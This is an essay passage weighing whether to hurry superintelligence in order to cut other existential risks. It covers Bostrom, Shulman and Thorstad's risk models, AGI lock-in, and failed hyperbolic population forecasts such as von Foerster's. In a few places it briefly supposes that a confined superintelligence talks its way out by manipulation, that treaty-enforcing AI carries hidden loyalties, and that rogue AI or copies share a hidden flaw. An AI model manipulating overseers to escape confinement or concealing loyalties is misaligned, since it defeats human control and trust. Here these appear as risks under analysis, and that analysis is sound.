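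Two years later Yudkowsky (2001) thought he knew how to build a friendly AI, and told the critics of AI that it was humanity's only path to survival. He calculated the chance of survival by multiplying the probabilities that AI comes before nanotechnology, that a friendly AI is possible, and that the first group to build an AI succeeds in making it friendly. If each were 70 per cent, humanity would have a 34 per cent chance. The formula gives humanity no chance if nanotechnology comes first, because Yudkowsky could not imagine such a world avoiding a short war. He argued that attack had been stronger than defence since the intercontinental missile, and that nanotechnology would widen the gap and remove whatever had prevented nuclear war. It would also provide computers so powerful that anyone could create an AI by brute force without understanding it, but it would do nothing to make that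 AI friendly. If a friendly AI came first, it would make nanotechnology easier to handle.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the argument its standard form. If superintelligence is possible, he reasoned, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to take that risk anyway. Superintelligence that arrives before nanotechnology and goes well can help with nanotechnology and many other dangers, whereas if nanotechnology arrives first, humanity has to survive both in turn. He concluded that the overall risk seems lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". His 2002 paper had allowed one main exception. If the safest route to superintelligence is to copy human minds onto computers, it might be better to have nanotechnology first, because it would make the copying much easier.

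Suppose nanotechnology carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 30 per cent risk. Facing nanotechnology first gives a 56 per cent chance of surviving both (0.8 × 0.7). Facing superintelligence first gives a 70 per cent chance, if it then removes the nanotechnology risk completely. But this assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it comes. If hurrying raised its risk from 30 per cent to more than 44 per cent, facing it first would be the more dangerous order. Bostrom asked for both care and speed, and his argument does not show how much of one to give up for the other.

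The early forecasts were wrong. No nanotechnological war had happened by 2015, and self-copying nanobots still do not exist. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the EA Forum, collects these forecasts. By the post's arithmetic, if the future could contain 10^52 lives, a project with one chance in 10^40 of saving them is worth a trillion lives today, which at $3,000 per life justifies spending $3 quadrillion. The post includes a request for $1 million a year. Yudkowsky later abandoned the argument and now campaigns against building superintelligence.

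The ordering argument could still hold with engineered pandemics in place of nanotechnology, its first example. But the failure of that example matters because the case for hurrying depends on how dangerous the other technology is and how soon it will arrive, and Yudkowsky was very confident about both.

### How superintelligence could lower the background risk

The argument also depends on superintelligence removing the other dangers. In a 2022 comment on the essay *The discount rate is not zero*, Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, listed seven developments that would probably bring the rate of existential catastrophe close to zero within a few centuries, if civilisation survives that long. EA Forum's *Time of perils* cites his list in support of the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity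 survives the present period. He mentions AI in only two of the seven, but superintelligence could bring all of them about much sooner.

Four of them concern protection and recovery. Wealth and technology would make people immune to natural disasters. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation would stop infectious diseases, including engineered ones. Neutral countries could survive a nuclear winter, and local production would shorten the supply chains that make modern economies fragile. Protection against disease matters most of the four, because engineered pandemics are among the largest background risks in Ord's estimate.

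All of this assumes that defence can keep up with attack, although the same research often helps both. Ord thinks it would be unwise to develop a way to deflect asteroids, because people could also use it to steer asteroids towards the Earth. Bostrom's 2003 list of technologies that a superintelligence would quickly develop includes weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. A government that expected its rival to acquire such weapons would have a reason to attack first. Defensive technology could therefore make the world more dangerous before it makes it safer.

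Better prediction and advice would reduce the risk of accidents and of misjudgements in a crisis. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would be better than people at predicting the results of policies. It could even estimate what people would want if they had thought about a question at great length. Such advice helps only if it is honest and leaders follow it. Governments already keep nuclear missiles on high alert although they have known about the danger of false alarms for decades, so ignorance is not the only problem. Like Vinge, Bostrom thought that a confined superintelligence might talk its way out. People who cannot match its reasoning would struggle to tell good advice from manipulation.

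To prevent war between states, Shulman proposes a treaty that AI would enforce. The parties would renounce weapons of mass destruction and hand enforcement to AI systems they build and inspect together, so none would have to trust the others. The same systems could in principle enforce the treaty for billions of years. For the treaty to work, inspectors would have to be able to tell what an AI system will do in new situations and whether somebody has given it a hidden loyalty. States would also have to sign while they still need each other's agreement, because a country far ahead in AI might prefer to dictate terms.

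Another commenter objected that misaligned AI could disrupt a world that already had aligned AI, and put the risk of extinction from this at perhaps 1 to 5 per cent a century. Shulman answered that a rogue AI is dangerous today because it would have room to multiply. The solar system could support trillions of AI systems for every human alive, and once aligned systems had filled that room, they would vastly outnumber any new rogue AI and could police it. He put the remaining risk at about one in a million a century, which corresponds to an expected lifetime of 100 million years. This estimate excludes the possibility that the world is a computer simulation that somebody could switch off. However, if the aligned systems were all copies of one AI, a hidden flaw that made one copy dangerous would also be present in the copies meant to police it.

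A singleton, meaning an authority with no rivals, could suppress wars and arms races without a treaty. Bostrom thought it might also be the only protection against a slower danger, the gradual loss of things people value through competition among digital minds. These minds can copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve quickly. Those that spend some of their resources on play or anything else people value would lose ground to those that spend everything on growth. A society could tax the growth-focused minds to protect the others, but societies without such a tax would outcompete it, so only a singleton could keep the policy going. Bostrom's examples of a singleton are a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence, and he thought either could contain many independent groups. However, nobody outside a singleton could correct it, so its goals would have to be good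 from the start or it would have to let its own members change them.

Settling space would protect humanity from disasters that strike a single planet. Den Otter's answer to Yudkowsky's forecast was that people needed a spacecraft to get out of harm's way. Space settlement helps most against natural dangers, but Ord put the risk from these at only one in 10,000 for the next century. A pathogen could travel to Mars with the colonists, and a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could follow them. Ćirković argues that distance will eventually protect people, because nothing travels faster than light and settlements many light years apart would have years of warning. Even a superintelligence could not build such a civilisation quickly, since a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take more than 40 years to reach the nearest star.

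### What a safer century is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a counterintuitive argument in *High risk, low reward*: under a wide range of assumptions, reducing existential risk is not more valuable when the risk is high. His argument concerns efforts to reduce existential risk in general. Even if some of these mechanisms work, it applies to superintelligence when the reason for building it is to make civilisation safer.

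He starts with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of a catastrophe that ends everything. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*, so the expected value of the future is

*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries of human life, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

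Suppose this century's risk falls by a fraction *f* while the risk in later centuries stays the same. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the uncertain future after it, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. The risk *r* cancels out because a higher risk leaves more to prevent but also shortens the expected future. Halving a 20 per cent risk is worth as much as halving a 2 per cent risk, and removing this century's risk completely is worth *v*, the value of one century.

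Measuring the reduction in percentage points makes the result worse for pessimists, because cutting the risk by one point is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20 per cent and 0.5*v* when it is 2 per cent.

One might object that later centuries will be worth more than this one, since they may hold more people with better lives. If the value of a century grows in proportion to time, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*/*r*. If it grows with the square of time, the cut is worth *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*². Both figures exceed *fv*, but they fall as the risk rises. With quadratic growth, a 10 per cent cut is worth almost 50,000 centuries like the present one when the risk is 0.2 per cent, and only 4.5 when it is 20 per cent.

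Superintelligence is also supposed to lower the risk in every later century. Cutting the risk permanently by a fraction *f* is worth *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of a century and *r* is the initial risk per century. If that risk is 20 per cent, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and one of nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries. The value becomes enormous only as *f* gets very close to one. Reducing the risk from 20 per cent to Shulman's one in a million would be worth about a million centuries. A superintelligence that made civilisation somewhat safer would therefore be worth far less than one that made it almost perfectly safe.

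### How a time of perils changes the result

Thorstad thinks the best way to combine high present risk with a very valuable future is the time of perils hypothesis. In his model the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then drops to a lower level *r*ₗ. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *v*(1 − *r*ₗ)/*r*ₗ.

The part before the plus sign is what people gain during the dangerous period, and this gain is always less than *v*. The part after it is the increase in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. The table shows Thorstad's results for a 10 per cent cut when the risk during the dangerous period is 20 per cent a century.

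| Risk per century after the peril | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

The dangerous period must be short and the later period extremely safe. If the later risk is Shulman's one in a million, the same cut in risk would be worth about 16,000 centuries if the peril lasted two centuries, but less than half a century if it lasted fifty centuries. Thorstad compares this to the situation of a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long life follows, it makes sense to spend a great deal to survive the weekend. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time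 left.

Superintelligence is an unusual case in the model because its arrival is a transition risk. Surviving it would make the future very valuable only if the takeoff also removed almost all of the background risk. On Ord's figures, the background risk from everything except AI is about 7 to 9 per cent a century, and a civilisation exposed to that forever has an expected future of only 10 to 13 centuries.

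If it did, the same arithmetic would favour a takeoff over no takeoff at any risk below about 99 per cent, because a future at 9 per cent a century is worth about 10*v* and a future at 0.1 per cent is worth 999*v*. That threshold assumes the choice is between a takeoff now and never having one. Suppose instead that a takeoff today has a 50 per cent risk and another century of research would halve it. Waiting then gives a 68 per cent chance of getting through both the century and the takeoff (0.91 × 0.75), against 50 per cent for going ahead at once. The time of perils is therefore a strong reason to reach safety eventually, but a much weaker reason to hurry.

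### Doubts about the time of perils, and replies

People who think existential risk is high usually blame new technology. Thorstad points out that future technology will be more powerful than today's, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will keep rising. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who popularised the phrase "time of perils", hoped that humanity would grow wise enough to control its inventions, and Ord hopes that it will become more patient and united. Thorstad doubts that unity would reduce risk enough. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's population came to care about everyone, it would be concerned for twenty times as many people, so preventing catastrophe would become at most twenty times as important to it. For India and China, which each have more than 15 per cent, the factor would be below seven. But reducing a risk from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent means making it 200 times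 smaller. Thorstad also doubts that patience would solve the problem, since voters would probably reject a government that was much more patient than they were.

He rejects space settlement for the reasons already given, and he doubts that growing wealth will lead societies to buy enough safety. He mentions AI only in a footnote, where he acknowledges the argument that it might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single authority, but says this raises too many questions to settle there. He therefore rejects several alternatives to superintelligence without refuting Bostrom or Shulman.

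Thorstad took up part of that question in another paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), which disputes the hypothesis that an intelligence explosion will make AI far more intelligent than any human. He argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Progress can stall at whichever step is hardest to speed up, such as running physical experiments. Computing has physical limits, and intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources that go into it. He concludes that Chalmers and Bostrom have not done enough to support the hypothesis.

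A defender could reply that millions of AI researchers might more than make up for the falling productivity of each one. Stabilisation also does not require an intelligence explosion, since a superintelligence that arrives after a century of steady progress can still build disease detectors and enforce treaties. A slow arrival would, however, lengthen the dangerous period. In Thorstad's table, extending that period from two centuries to ten reduces the value of the same cut in risk from 16*v* to 2.8*v* when the later risk is 0.1 per cent.

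Shulman replies to pessimists that anyone who expects a short future must be over 99 per cent sure that civilisation will not reach a safe and stable state. He thinks it is more than 50 per cent likely to reach one. If the risk per century is equally likely to be permanently 20 per cent or permanently one in a million, the average is about 10 per cent. At that average rate, civilisation would have a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving 50 centuries. The true chance is about 50 per cent, because civilisation would almost certainly survive at the lower rate. Any estimate of how long civilisation will last therefore depends mainly on the chance that it becomes safe.

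*The discount rate is not zero*, the essay on which Shulman was commenting, gives reasons to doubt that this possibility is as likely as he thinks. It argues that old threats linger, people keep inventing new ones, and using them takes less and less skill. An aligned AI might later become misaligned, or somebody might steal or manipulate it, so protection would have to continue forever. The essay estimates that humanity can expect another 8,200 years, compared with the 100 million implied by Shulman's figure. Another commenter added that danger grows with the number of people who can cause it. The risk each high-security disease laboratory poses may be acceptable with ten laboratories but not with a hundred.

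Shulman's argument relies on his estimate of 50 per cent, not on a tiny probability as the grey-goo satire does. No society has ever been policed by AI, so there is no record to check that estimate against. His list shows how risk could fall to almost nothing, but it is much weaker evidence that risk will fall that far.

### Stability through tyranny or lock-in

Keeping risk very low after a takeoff would require institutions that hardly ever fail. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman examined whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, would make such institutions possible. Lock-in means fixing institutions or values for so long that later generations cannot change them.

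Past regimes lost control of their goals because rulers died, successors wanted something else, officials disobeyed and later readers reinterpreted founding documents. AGI could remove each of these causes. A regime could store many copies of a detailed description of its goals and use error correction to keep them exact. It could also preserve AI systems that understood the goals and consult them about new situations. Other AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, and the regime could check them against the originals and reset any that had drifted. If no rival was strong enough to overthrow it, such a regime could probably pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. This is a claim about what would be technically possible, not a prediction that anyone will do it.

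Their reasoning applies to bad goals as well as good ones. Bostrom had earlier argued that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, because an agent will not deliberately change what it wants. He offered this as reassurance, but a superintelligence built to serve a small group would be just as faithful to that group. He also warned that people might ask for a "false utopia", which looks desirable to them but has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing.

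Thorstad's model multiplies the value of a century by the expected number of centuries. If the risk of extinction is one in a million per century, the expected number is about a million, so the total is about a million times the value of one century. That total is negative if life under the stable order is worse than not existing. A low risk of extinction is therefore a benefit only if life under that order is worth living.

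Defenders of a singleton can answer that it might only enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction and leave people free to argue about everything else, as Bostrom's democratic version could. Such a limited order seems much safer than a complete lock-in, but it is hard to decide who may amend the ban. If people can change it, they may one day abandon it, and the risk is no longer one in a million, whereas a ban that nobody can change would make even an honest mistake in the original wording permanent.

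### Problems that come before an aligned superintelligence can help

A supporter of the ordering argument might accept all this and propose concentrating on alignment, then asking an aligned superintelligence to solve the remaining problems, including how to avoid tyranny. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, considers this proposal. It argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while human institutions would still work at roughly their present speed. At ten times the pace, the 13 days of the Cuban Missile Crisis would shrink to about 31 hours.

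They agree that people can leave many problems to later and more capable AI. The exceptions are problems that become urgent before aligned superintelligence exists, or that people settle early in a way that is hard to reverse. AI might help someone design a biological weapon well before it can protect everyone from one. A small group might seize power during the takeoff, and the superintelligence would then answer to that group. The first countries or companies to reach valuable resources in space might keep them permanently. Early laws about the rights of digital minds could also have lasting effects.

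Timing also affects agreements. Countries may be willing to share power while none of them knows who will lead in AI, but once the leader is known, that country may lose interest. An aligned superintelligence could then draft a better treaty, but it could not restore the uncertainty under which everyone would have signed.

This objection makes the ordering argument's conclusion less attractive without refuting the argument. Many of the dangers arise during a takeoff, before the benefits of superintelligence arrive at its end. A realistic estimate of the transition risk has to include those dangers, and preparing for them may take more time than a hurried takeoff would allow.

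The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen doubts that successful alignment would remove the main danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI). In *ASI existential risk*, he argues that the danger lies in the power ASI would confer and in how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to create. A machine that escapes human control is one risk, but a machine that people fully control can also give them the knowledge to destroy civilisation. Nielsen thinks many people have mistakenly dismissed existential risk because they find the idea of a rogue machine implausible. He also worries that alignment work makes AI more useful and so speeds up progress towards dangerous capabilities.

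His argument resembles Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, with superintelligence making the dangerous discoveries. A well-aligned AI would refuse to help a murderer, but that protects people only if every sufficiently capable system refuses, including copied, stolen or retrained ones. These systems must also refuse harmless-looking questions whose answers would be dangerous in combination, without refusing most questions about biology and physics.

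Shulman would presumably answer that aligned AI could police the others and stop anyone who tried to use such knowledge. This might work, but it requires more than AI systems that do what their users want. Somebody would have to give the policing systems authority over those users, which brings back the risk of tyranny. A takeoff that produced billions of obedient assistants without effective limits on their use could raise the background risk even if every assistant was perfectly aligned.

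## What growth records say about whether a singularity is coming

The case for or against a takeoff matters less if a takeoff is unlikely. One kind of evidence about its likelihood is the long record of world population and economic output, both of which grew faster and faster for much of history. Several researchers have fitted curves to that record, and some curves reach infinity on a definite date. The most famous of these dates, 13 November 2026, has now passed, and the reasons that forecast failed also apply to forecasts about AI.

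### Why some growth reaches infinity

Exponential growth, the kind in Kurzweil's forecasts, never reaches infinity. Its equation is d*N*/d*t* = *rN*, where *N* is the number of people and the growth rate *r* is constant.

Hyperbolic growth is faster because the growth rate itself rises with the population. Suppose that everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, so twice as many people produce twice as many ideas. Suppose also that ideas such as better crops allow the same land to support more people. The growth rate is then *cN* instead of a constant *r*, and the equation becomes d*N*/d*t* = *cN*². It is easiest to solve by following 1/*N*, which falls by the same amount *c* every year. A quantity that falls steadily must reach zero on some date, *t*\*. Since 1/*N* = *c*(*t*\* − *t*), the population is

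*N* = 1/(*c*(*t*\* − *t*)),

which becomes infinite at *t*\*.

Each doubling takes half the time left before the singular date. A population 200 years from that date doubles in 100 years, then in 50, then in 25, and so on, doubling infinitely many times within the 200 years. An exponentially growing population that also took 100 years to double would double only twice in that period.

No real population can become infinite, so the growth has to change before *t*\*. The equation doesn't show how it will change or how early. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) shows one reason for this by deriving the hyperbola as an approximation to a more general growth law. The approximation works only while the population is small by the model's standards, so it breaks down as *t*\* approaches.

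### Von Foerster's doomsday

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) started from the usual model of animal populations, in which crowding slows growth until numbers level off, as with fruit flies in a milk bottle. They suggested that humans are different because they communicate and form coalitions. A large enough coalition acts almost like a single player in a game against nature, so additional people might speed up growth.

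To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They fitted a curve by least squares, a method that minimises the sum of the squared errors, and obtained

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *t* is the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. The margin of error on the date was five and a half years either way, so the precise day meant nothing. The decimal does point to the middle of November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

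The table compares the curve with the actual population. The figures for 1927, 1974 and 1987 are milestones listed in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), and the others are rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
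| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years after the paper appeared, its curve was below the real population. The economist Javier Birchenall looked back at it in *Science* in October 2026 and found, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), that hyperbolic growth had predicted population better than conventional projections, which repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s. The mathematician Brad Willms pointed out in a talk, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, that the real population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The curve gives 5.6 billion for that year, very close to the real figure. It overtook the real population soon afterwards, and by 2020 it was more than three times as high.

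The curve also fails for the distant past. As von Foerster and his colleagues noted, it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

### Why the population left the curve

Researchers disagree about when the population diverged from the curve. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) says the divergence began in the 1960s, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says it became evident from the late 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), dates it to around 1993.

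Much of the disagreement disappears when the growth rate and the total population are considered separately. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* reports that growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963. The curve required only 1.6 per cent that year, so the population was growing faster than the curve required. The required rate rose to 1.9 per cent by 1975 and 2.9 per cent by 1993, while actual growth slowed. The lead from the 1960s kept the total above the curve for about two decades after the growth rate had fallen below the required rate. Judged by the total alone, the forecast would have seemed to be doing well long after the process behind it had stopped.

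Some demographers rejected the forecast at once. According to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), they pointed out that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. The curve would have required a faster doubling by the spring of 2025. Harold Dorn, one of the critics, wrote in 1962 that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time. It did prove unreliable, but only after the curve had stayed close to the actual population for three more decades.

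The main cause of the slowdown was the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first and birth rates follow. The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that the population had boomed because better nutrition, sanitation and medicine kept more children alive, not because people were having many more. Death rates can only fall so far, and once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The global birth rate is now just under half its 1960 level, and the United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

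Spears concludes that von Foerster misunderstood where population growth comes from. This is true of births, but ideas such as the germ theory of disease and the sewer did support more people for as long as hunger and disease limited the population. When parents grew richer and more secure, they no longer had more children as output rose. That broke the loop between population and ideas, although more people may still produce more ideas.

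### Later models and later dates

The economist Michael Kremer set out the standard economic model of the feedback loop between population and technology in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In his model, technology limits how many people the land can feed, and the number of people determines how fast technology improves. He compared population figures going back a million years and found that the population had generally grown faster when it was larger.

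Kremer also used a natural experiment. When the ice age ended, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time European ships reconnected them, and they had. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, the smallest region, died out. This is better evidence for the mechanism than a fitted curve, although there are only five regions and they differed in many ways besides population. Kremer gave no date for a singularity, because his model includes a demographic transition in which people above a certain income have fewer children.

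In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette estimated that a singularity would occur in 2052, give or take ten years. They used the equation d*p*/d*t* = *rp*^(1+*δ*), where *p* is the population. If *δ* is zero, growth is exponential, but if it is at all above zero, *p* becomes infinite in a finite time. They applied this idea to population, economic output and stock market indices, and took the resulting date to mark an abrupt change to some new regime. They also described a related equation with a singularity at which only the growth rate becomes infinite and the population stays finite.

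Their fits to population show how loosely the data determine the date. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, notes that they tried singular dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. A larger exponent can offset a later date. A date near 2100 with an exponent of 1.17, suggested on the interactive page *End of the world in 2026?*, also fits reasonably well. Refitting can also hide a failure. *Hominid evolution* (2010) moved the singular date back and found no clear deviation from the hyperbola, although the original equation already overestimated population by more than 50 per cent that year.

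Growth in world output should have slowed less than population growth, because people who have fewer children can still grow richer. *A Compact Mathematical Model* found that output from the year 1 to 1973 followed a steeper curve than population, with the denominator being the square of the time left before the curve reaches infinity. Output would have this squared form if population and output per person both grew hyperbolically towards the same date, because output is the product of the two.

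David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, modelled the growth of world output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Earlier researchers had drawn a smooth curve and treated every deviation from it as noise. Roodman built chance into the growth process itself, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects all later growth. His model therefore produces a range of possible histories, in which output explodes at different dates. He fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE and found that an explosion was almost inevitable, with a median date of 2047.

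Roodman did not take this as a forecast of infinite wealth, which would contradict physics and does not fit the richest countries, where income per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for two centuries. When he added natural resources that production can use up, explosive growth depleted them faster and output then collapsed. He concluded that the good fit to the past suggests an unstable system more than endless growth. The result does not show that collapse is likely, because that depends on how quickly production uses up resources and whether technology can replace them, and the historical record of output provides little evidence on either.

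### Whether the record shows a hyperbola at all

Nobody counted the world's population before modern times. Historians infer ancient totals from tax records, settlement sizes and guesses about farming, and fill the gaps by assuming fairly smooth change. Von Foerster and his colleagues removed estimates that seemed to be copied from one another, but the remaining estimates could still share an assumption. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early figures are too unreliable to distinguish a steady acceleration from a few separate jumps, such as the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

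The two histories support different forecasts. If growth has accelerated steadily for ten thousand years, the slowdown since the 1960s looks like an interruption that a new source of ideas might end. If there were only a few jumps, the record shows that another is possible but not when it will come.

Yakovenko's analysis supports the jumps, at least for population. In his data, the population grew exponentially until about 3000 BCE, roughly tripling every three thousand years. Growth then slowly accelerated until about 1700, along a curve that would have reached infinity in 3130. Around 1693 the speed of growth quadrupled, and the population switched to a hyperbola that would reach infinity in 2030. An analyst who had these figures in 1690 would have been wrong about the date by 1,100 years. That is hard to reconcile with von Foerster's claim that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday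 to within 110 years.

Birchenall gives an example that errs in the other direction. Someone in 200 BCE who extended Neolithic trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000. He thinks von Foerster and his colleagues similarly mistook the conditions of their own time for permanent features of human history.

Yakovenko attributes the jump around 1700 to fossil fuels, because the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide was proportional to population from 1700 to 2000. This correlation does not show whether fuel allowed the population to grow or a larger population burned more fuel. If cheap energy caused most of the growth, the hyperbola is poor evidence for a feedback loop between people and ideas, or for the view that AI could restart it.

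Yakovenko's forecast shows that a close fit to past data doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction. He added a term that smooths out the singularity, and the resulting curve closely matched world population from 1700 to 2023 and predicted a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030. Popular Science already puts the population at about 8.3 billion. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the United Nations figures, but even those would have to level off almost immediately for his prediction to be right.

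### Whether AI could restore the loop

If the loop broke because richer people stopped having more children, a machine that produces ideas could restore it. Money can buy more computers, but it cannot quickly buy more human researchers, who take decades to raise and train. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, calls 1960 the year the singularity was cancelled and suggests that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, credited most of the essay's good ideas to Paul Christiano and labelled it very speculative, as heard at the start of the SSC Podcast (2019) version.

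In the new loop, output would fund more computers, which would run more AI researchers, whose ideas would raise output further. AI software could also improve itself without new hardware, since doubling its efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Whether this leads to hyperbolic growth depends on how much harder each improvement is than the one before.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. There are now twice as many AI researchers, but the easy ideas are gone. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the last, the second takes 9 months, the third takes less than 7, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each needs twice as much, every doubling takes 12 months and growth is exponential. If each needs two and a half times as much, the second takes 15 months, the third takes almost 19, and progress slows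 down even though AI is doing all the research. The number that separates an explosion from a slowdown plays the same role as *δ* in Johansen and Sornette's equation.

This calculation assumes that AI does all the research. If people still had to do a fifth of the work at their old speed, research could never go more than five times as fast, however fast the AI became. Slow experiments, one of Thorstad's reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion, would limit the pace in the same way. The share of research that AI performs is therefore a poor guide to how much research has sped up.

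Researchers' own impressions can mislead too. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. Newer systems have far surpassed the early 2025 tools used in the trial, so it does not measure how useful AI is to programmers now. It is still a good reason to measure the pace of research rather than rely on researchers' estimates.

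In 2026 the AI company Anthropic found no sustained doubling of pace. This counts against the claim that an explosion is already well under way, but it is weaker evidence on whether one has begun. In the fast example above, more than two years pass before a doubling takes less than half as long as the first one did. A loop strong enough to explode within four years could look like ordinary rapid progress for most of that time. One doubling of pace would not prove that the loop is hyperbolic either, because a useful tool can speed up research once, after which the pace stays steady. Stronger evidence would be a series of doublings, each quicker than the last, that continues without more spending on computers and staff.

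Birchenall applies his warning about population to AI. According to Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione*, he accepts that the current pace of AI progress may be real and important, but denies that it makes ever faster growth inevitable. The population record also supports him because the total stayed on its predicted course for decades after its growth rate had begun to fall. Anyone watching AI should therefore pay more attention to changes in the rate of progress than to the latest result.

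### What a fitted curve can show about survival

In the 1960 paper's equation, d*N*/d*t* = *cN*², the population can only rise, so the equation cannot describe a collapse or estimate how likely one is. News reports still often describe the paper as a forecast of human extinction, and its most quoted line is that people's great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death". Roodman's model produces a collapse only after he adds resources that can run out.

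After every plague and war of the past two thousand years, population growth more than made up the losses, so the fit to the past is some evidence about disasters of that size. It is not evidence about an engineered pandemic or a misaligned superintelligence, which have no counterpart in the data. Survivorship bias affects this record too.

Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, draws a much darker conclusion from the same acceleration. He starts from the "hard steps" model, in which intelligent life appears only after several very improbable evolutionary events. Assuming six such steps, he dates the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1700 and argues that it began a terminal phase of human existence. He compares the growth that followed to a cancer, which also begins after a cell undergoes several unlikely changes. His date agrees well with Yakovenko's, but that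 supports only the timing of the acceleration. His claim that the growth must end in death rests on the comparison with cancer, and many other things grow quickly and then stop.

Von Foerster and his colleagues did not think doomsday was inevitable. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would roughly halve the birth rate, and mentioned that others had suggested measures such as heavy taxes on families with more than two children. The birth rate has since halved, so a defender could argue that the forecast helped prevent the doomsday it predicted. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that researchers at a Vienna conference marking the predicted date discussed whether such warnings prevent catastrophes or make matters worse. Fear of overpopulation did harm people by contributing to India's forced sterilisation campaigns of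 1975 to 1977 and to China's one-child policy, and Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen without either.

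## Models of when to launch superintelligence

Anyone able to build superintelligence could also wait, which would give researchers time to reduce the transition risk but expose humanity to the background risk for longer. Binder's (2021) simple model of this trade-off treats the launch as a single event whose date humanity can choose. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) develops more detailed models of the same kind and often arrives at much earlier dates, mainly because he maximises the life expectancy of people alive today, while Binder maximises the chance that humanity survives.

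### Maximising humanity's chance of survival

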